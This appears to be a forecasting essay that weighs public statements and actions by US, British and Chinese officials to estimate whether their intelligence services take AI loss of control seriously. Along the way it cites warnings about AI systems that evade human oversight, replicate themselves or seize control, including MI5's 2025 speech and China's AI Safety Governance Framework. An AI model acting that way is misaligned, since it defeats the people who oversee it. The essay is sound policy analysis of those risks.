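Jay Clayton has been Director of National Intelligence since 3 August, according to ODNI's *Jay Clayton Sworn In As Director Of National Intelligence* (2026). His statements as a nominee are of little use in judging whether he takes loss of control seriously. *Statement of Jay Clayton* (Clayton, 2026) does not mention AI, but he had only a few minutes and spent them on his career and the duties of the office. At the hearing he discussed AI as part of economic and technological competition with China, according to IANS's *Trump Intelligence nominee puts China's economic challenge, AI in focus*. Senator Michael Bennet then asked him in writing about foreign adversaries and AI, and Clayton promised to work to stop adversaries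 from using it against the United States (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, *Post-Hearing Questions for the Record for Walter Clayton*, 2026). Bennet asked only about adversaries, so the answer could reveal little about Clayton's other views on AI.

Clayton's statements since then count for more. In October, after Trump put him in charge of the Super Intelligence Force, he told The Wall Street Journal that not being first would increase "the identified and unidentified risks, particularly from our adversaries", as quoted in Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). On 16 October, the day after the force's first meeting, he gave an interview to CNBC in which, according to Frudd's *Trump Admin, US Businesses 'Need To Be Wary' Of AI Espionage* (2026), he linked many AI risks to cybersecurity and digital infrastructure, said AI "amplifies" old cyber risks, and named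 China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as countries to stay ahead of.

The force had agreed the previous day to look at "model control and accountability", so Clayton certainly knew of the subject, yet he didn't raise it in the part of the interview that Frudd reports. But CNBC's viewers are investors, and the interviewer was asking about espionage because prosecutors had just accused an OpenAI engineer of hiding a recording device in one of the company's offices. Clayton also has no background in technology, and he works for a president who has rejected calls to slow down. If a worried director would have mentioned loss of control 25% of the time and an unworried one 5%, the likelihood ratio for his silence is 75% to 95%, or about 0.8. She uses 0.7 to 1 for all of Clayton's statements.

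Bennet described the National Intelligence Council as depleted and asked Clayton to reverse Gabbard's decision to abolish its Strategic Futures Group. The group assessed long-term trends in technology, among other duties, and produced the *Global Trends* reports. Clayton said he would review the office. Without the group, Americans have lost the public reports where a warning about AI in the 2030s would most naturally have appeared, so the lack of such a warning is now weaker evidence of what the agencies believe. There may also be nobody left whose job is to form a view. The forecaster shouldn't treat an agency with no view on loss of control as one that has dismissed it.

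### United States: what officials did

The evidence from June 2026 onwards supports the hypothesis more. It includes the orders on controllable AI in Trump's memorandum, the accord's controls on unintended access, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's remark about uncontrollable agents. The accord and Bessent's remark came after the attack on Hugging Face, when any White House would have had to say something, so the forecaster counts the three as one group with a ratio of only 1.3 to 2.

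The charter of the Super Intelligence Force belongs to that group. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, drawing on The Wall Street Journal, reported that the force's members will review the government's current mechanisms for reporting breaches and hacks, and recommend how to strengthen the federal response under existing authorities. Officials who expected to need new powers would probably not have limited the recommendations to existing authorities. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) adds that the force will consult consumers, religious organisations and infrastructure companies, so part of its purpose is to reassure people.

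The government's conduct suggests the opposite. It spends little on testing advanced models, has kept its testing centre from publishing results, and has closed the futures group. The forecaster uses 0.7 to 0.95 for these actions.

In April, a month after the agencies had called human control essential, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, announced that AI had produced an intelligence report with no human involvement, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). He expected the agency to have AI "co-workers" in all its analytic platforms within two years. The forecaster leaves the report out of the calculation because a machine-written report does no harm until somebody acts on it, so an agency worried about loss of control might also have produced one.

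### Britain: a speech that the rival can't explain

Ken McCallum, the director general of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, gave his annual public speech on threats on 16 October 2025. He first described how people were misusing AI, with terrorists using it for propaganda, weapons research and reconnaissance, and hostile states using it to manipulate elections and improve cyberattacks. He then turned to what he called the next frontier, the potential future risks from "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control".

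The rival reading doesn't fit this sentence, because McCallum had already dealt with misuse, MI5 doesn't operate missile launchers, and a system that evades control is by definition unapproved. He said he was choosing his words carefully because of the risk of hype, was not predicting Hollywood scenarios, and was on the whole an optimist about technology. He also said that AI might never mean harm, but that it would be reckless to ignore its potential to cause harm.

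McCallum's vocabulary is partly borrowed. The ministers' statement at the 2024 Seoul summit, which Britain co-hosted, described models that escape human oversight. A speechwriter could have found the phrase there or at the AI Security Institute, which McCallum praised in the same passage. But nothing required the head of MI5 to mention the subject.

His motives weaken the speech as evidence. A security service benefits from appearing to look ahead, particularly when it wants to recruit engineers, and the speech required little of him. He also said only that MI5 and its partners were thinking deeply about the question, which a director might say about a danger he considered unlikely. If a director whose service took loss of control seriously would have included such a passage 40% of the time, and one whose service didn't would have included it 8%, the likelihood ratio is 5. The forecaster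 uses a range of 3 to 8, the highest for any single item in the three countries.

The speech was also about 14 months old by December 2026. This is less of a problem because the incidents of the following summer were of the kind he had described, and are unlikely to have made MI5 less worried.

### Britain: the risk texts

In July 2025 the British government published its first *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which covers 26 continuing problems, including AI, in areas such as security, technology, the environment and the economy. Officials had left AI out of the scored scenarios in the 2023 National Risk Register and referred it to this separate process. A list of long-term risks published in 2025 would almost certainly have included AI even if officials were worried only about jobs, fraud or disinformation and not about losing control of it, so the ratio is 1 to 1.3.

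The National Risk Register of January 2025 again had no scored scenario in which an AI system acts outside its operators' control. Since officials have little reason to hide an accident scenario, the secret version probably doesn't have one either. But to include a scenario, officials need to describe a reasonable worst case, and they could fear the danger without being able to do that. The forecaster uses 0.75 to 1, and she doesn't count the two documents' omissions as separate evidence, since the same department decided which risks went in each.

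Government spending also supports what McCallum said in his speech. For example, researchers at the AI Security Institute built a set of tests called RepliBench to measure whether a model has the skills needed to copy itself to other computers. Officials who weren't worried about loss of control would have had less reason to pay for that. The institute probably also informed McCallum's speech, so its work isn't fully independent evidence, and she gives it only 1.3 to 2.

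### China: authority and explicitness

The most authoritative Chinese documents are the least explicit about loss of control. In February 2025 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, jointly issued a national emergency plan to replace one from the 2000s. The new plan lists AI safety risks among the dangers that officials must monitor and prepare for, alongside older ones such as epidemics and cyberattacks.

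This text can't be boilerplate from the old plan, and local governments have to write their own plans to fit it. But the Chinese word *anquan* means safety and security, and Chinese regulators use it for banned political content, leaked data and fraud as well as for runaway systems. The plan doesn't describe a loss of control. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, has the same problem, since it calls in general terms for monitoring AI risks. The forecaster gives the plan and the amendment together a ratio of 1 to 1.3.

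The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 explicitly addresses the risk of AI escaping human control, which is a separate issue from whether humans must approve air strikes. China's national computer emergency response centre released it in September 2025, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. The first version, from 2024, had already warned that future AI might acquire resources by itself, replicate itself and try to seize control from humans. The second version made preventing loss of control one of its principles.

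The framework is only guidance, though. Technical bodies wrote it with research institutes and companies, and a Chinese company that ignored its passages on loss of control would break no law. The technical bodies also published it in English, which suggests that they wanted foreigners to see China as a responsible power. Warnings copied from the 2024 version are weaker evidence, but the strengthened ones keep their value. The framework deserves a ratio well above 3 as evidence of what China's technical advisers think. But it deserves a lower ratio as evidence of what the people who assess threats for the leadership think, because neither it nor the emergency plan comes from the Ministry of State Security, the main civilian intelligence service. She uses a ratio of 1.5 to 3.

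Xi Jinping's remark that AI must remain under human control and China's signature on the Bletchley Declaration each add little. Together they get 1 to 1.3.

China's conduct is mixed evidence. Providers of generative AI services must pass an official assessment before they release a model to the public, a heavier duty than any American company faces. But the tests mostly cover prohibited content, discrimination and users' rights. In August 2025 the State Council published a plan for spreading AI through the economy, which aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. A leadership that feared losing control of agents might still want that if it trusted its own supervision. The ratio is 0.7 to 1.

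### The combined estimate

Each row below is a group of evidence that the forecaster counts once.

| Country | Evidence | Ratio | Main reason for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2026 assessment and testimony | 1.5 to 3 | Weapons explain part of the wording |
| | Strategy, older assessments, Senate bill | 0.75 to 1 | Short horizons, other subjects |
| | Clayton's statements | 0.7 to 1 | Audience of investors, president's priorities |
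| | Memorandum, accord, task force, Bessent | 1.3 to 2 | Events forced a response |
| | Budgets, testing centre, futures group | 0.7 to 0.95 | Delay, secrecy, doubts about what money can do |
| Britain | McCallum's speech | 3 to 8 | Explicit and unforced, but cheap |
| | *Chronic Risks Analysis* | 1 to 1.3 | AI would be there anyway |
| | National Risk Register | 0.75 to 1 | Five-year window |
| | AI Security Institute's work | 1.3 to 2 | Costly, but not independent of the speech |
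| China | Emergency plan and Cybersecurity Law | 1 to 1.3 | High authority, vague wording |
| | Framework 2.0 | 1.5 to 3 | Explicit wording, low authority |
| | Xi's remark and Bletchley | 1 to 1.3 | Cheap talk to foreigners |
| | Testing rules and adoption targets | 0.7 to 1 | Mostly about content and growth |

Multiplying a country's lowest figures gives the least that the evidence could be worth, and multiplying its highest gives the most. For the United States these products are about 0.7 and 5.7, so at the low end the whole public record slightly lowers the probability. The middle value, the geometric mean of the two products, is about 2 for the United States, 7.8 for Britain and 2.3 for China.

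| Country | 30%, all ratios lowest | 30%, middle | 30%, all ratios highest | 10%, middle | 50%, middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 23% | 46% | 71% | 18% | 67% |
| Britain | 56% | 77% | 90% | 46% | 89% |
| China | 31% | 50% | 68% | 20% | 70% |

The ratios are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If each one is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a log scale, and the errors are independent, the estimate starting from 30% would lie nine times out of ten between 35% and 58% for the United States, 66% and 85% for Britain, and 40% and 60% for China.

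It is therefore about as likely as not that American analysts take loss of control seriously. The record is too thin to support either the headline that spy agencies fear runaway AI or Klippenstein's conclusion that they see AI only as magnifying existing threats. Somebody senior was concerned enough to put a striking sentence into the testimony, but there is no sign that analysts had studied the question before the summer, and the office best placed to study it has closed.

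British officials probably take loss of control over AI seriously, but this conclusion depends heavily on one speech by McCallum. If heads of intelligence services now routinely say such things, his passage might deserve a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, which would lower the middle estimate from 77% to about 51%.

The middle estimate for China is close to the American one, but it is uncertain for a different reason. Chinese technical bodies have written about loss of control more plainly than any American agency, but it is unclear how many people above them agree. If a Central Committee text discussed loss of control as explicitly as the framework does, that would justify a much higher estimate.

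All the figures start from the same 30% so that readers can compare the countries, but a reader who knows the officials would do better to use her own starting point. The attack on Hugging Face is a reason to start higher for December than for the spring in all three countries. The table covers only evidence about officials, so it omits the attack, which is evidence about AI that officials have seen.

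The official position on loss of control is much clearer than the analysts' judgement. All three governments have now endorsed texts that treat it as a danger to prevent. None of them appears to work on the assumption that it will happen soon, though Britain, which pays researchers to measure the danger, comes closest.

### AI-enabled cyberattack as a contrast

The same procedure gives firmer answers when applied to another hypothesis, that the agencies expect AI to make serious cyberattacks noticeably easier within about two years.

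American intelligence chiefs have warned for a decade that AI could worsen cyber threats. The Hill's *Intelligence chief warns of threats from AI* reports that James Clapper, director of national intelligence under Barack Obama, put increased vulnerability to cyberattack first in a list of risks from wider AI use that also included accidents and unemployment. The agencies wrote of AI-generated viruses in 2024. In March 2026 Gabbard's office forecast that AI would "likely accelerate" cyber threats and cited a data-extortion campaign from August 2025, specifying the kinds of victim. Clayton repeated the point in October. These officials served presidents who disagreed about most things, and they addressed different audiences.

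The two pages on cyber threats in the 2026 assessment don't mention AI. The agencies address the connection in half a sentence of the AI section, saying that AI could influence offensive and defensive cyber operations. In *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong*, Montgomery and Yang (2026) praised the agencies for treating AI as a force multiplier for adversaries but thought the agencies hedged on specific cyber operations already under way. Someone who applied Klippenstein's method to the cyber pages would wrongly conclude that American intelligence saw no connection between AI and hacking.

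The government's actions are consistent with these documents. In June it cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models over fears of cyber misuse, and the NSA had reportedly tested one of them on classified networks. The Five Eyes agencies then told companies to expect a transformation within months. Senator Warner's account of the test and the NSA's signature on that statement probably draw on the same results, so the forecaster gives them a combined likelihood ratio of 3 to 6. She gives the assessments and testimony a ratio of 1.5 to 2.5, and the restriction the same, allowing for its quick reversal. Multiplying these ratios gives about 7 to 38, which raises a probability of 30% to between 74% and 94%.

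In May 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published an assessment of how AI would affect the cyber threat up to 2027. There is no counterpart on loss of control. The centre judged that AI would "almost certainly" continue to make parts of hacking operations more effective, a phrase British analysts use for probabilities of about 95% or more. Because the forecast has a date and a level of confidence, readers will be able to check it. Likelihood ratios of 4 to 8 for the assessment and 1.5 to 2 for the centre's signature on the Five Eyes statement give a probability of 72% to 87%.

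The Chinese estimate rises less, to between 39% and 63%, using a likelihood ratio between 1.5 and 4. The governance framework lists AI-assisted cyberattacks as a risk, but Chinese agencies have published no comparable forecast, and their publications on hacking often accuse the United States of it.

The estimates stay high even after allowing for the cyber agencies' motive to exaggerate, because the American government also acted against its own goal of selling AI abroad. No government has yet given up anything comparable over loss of control.
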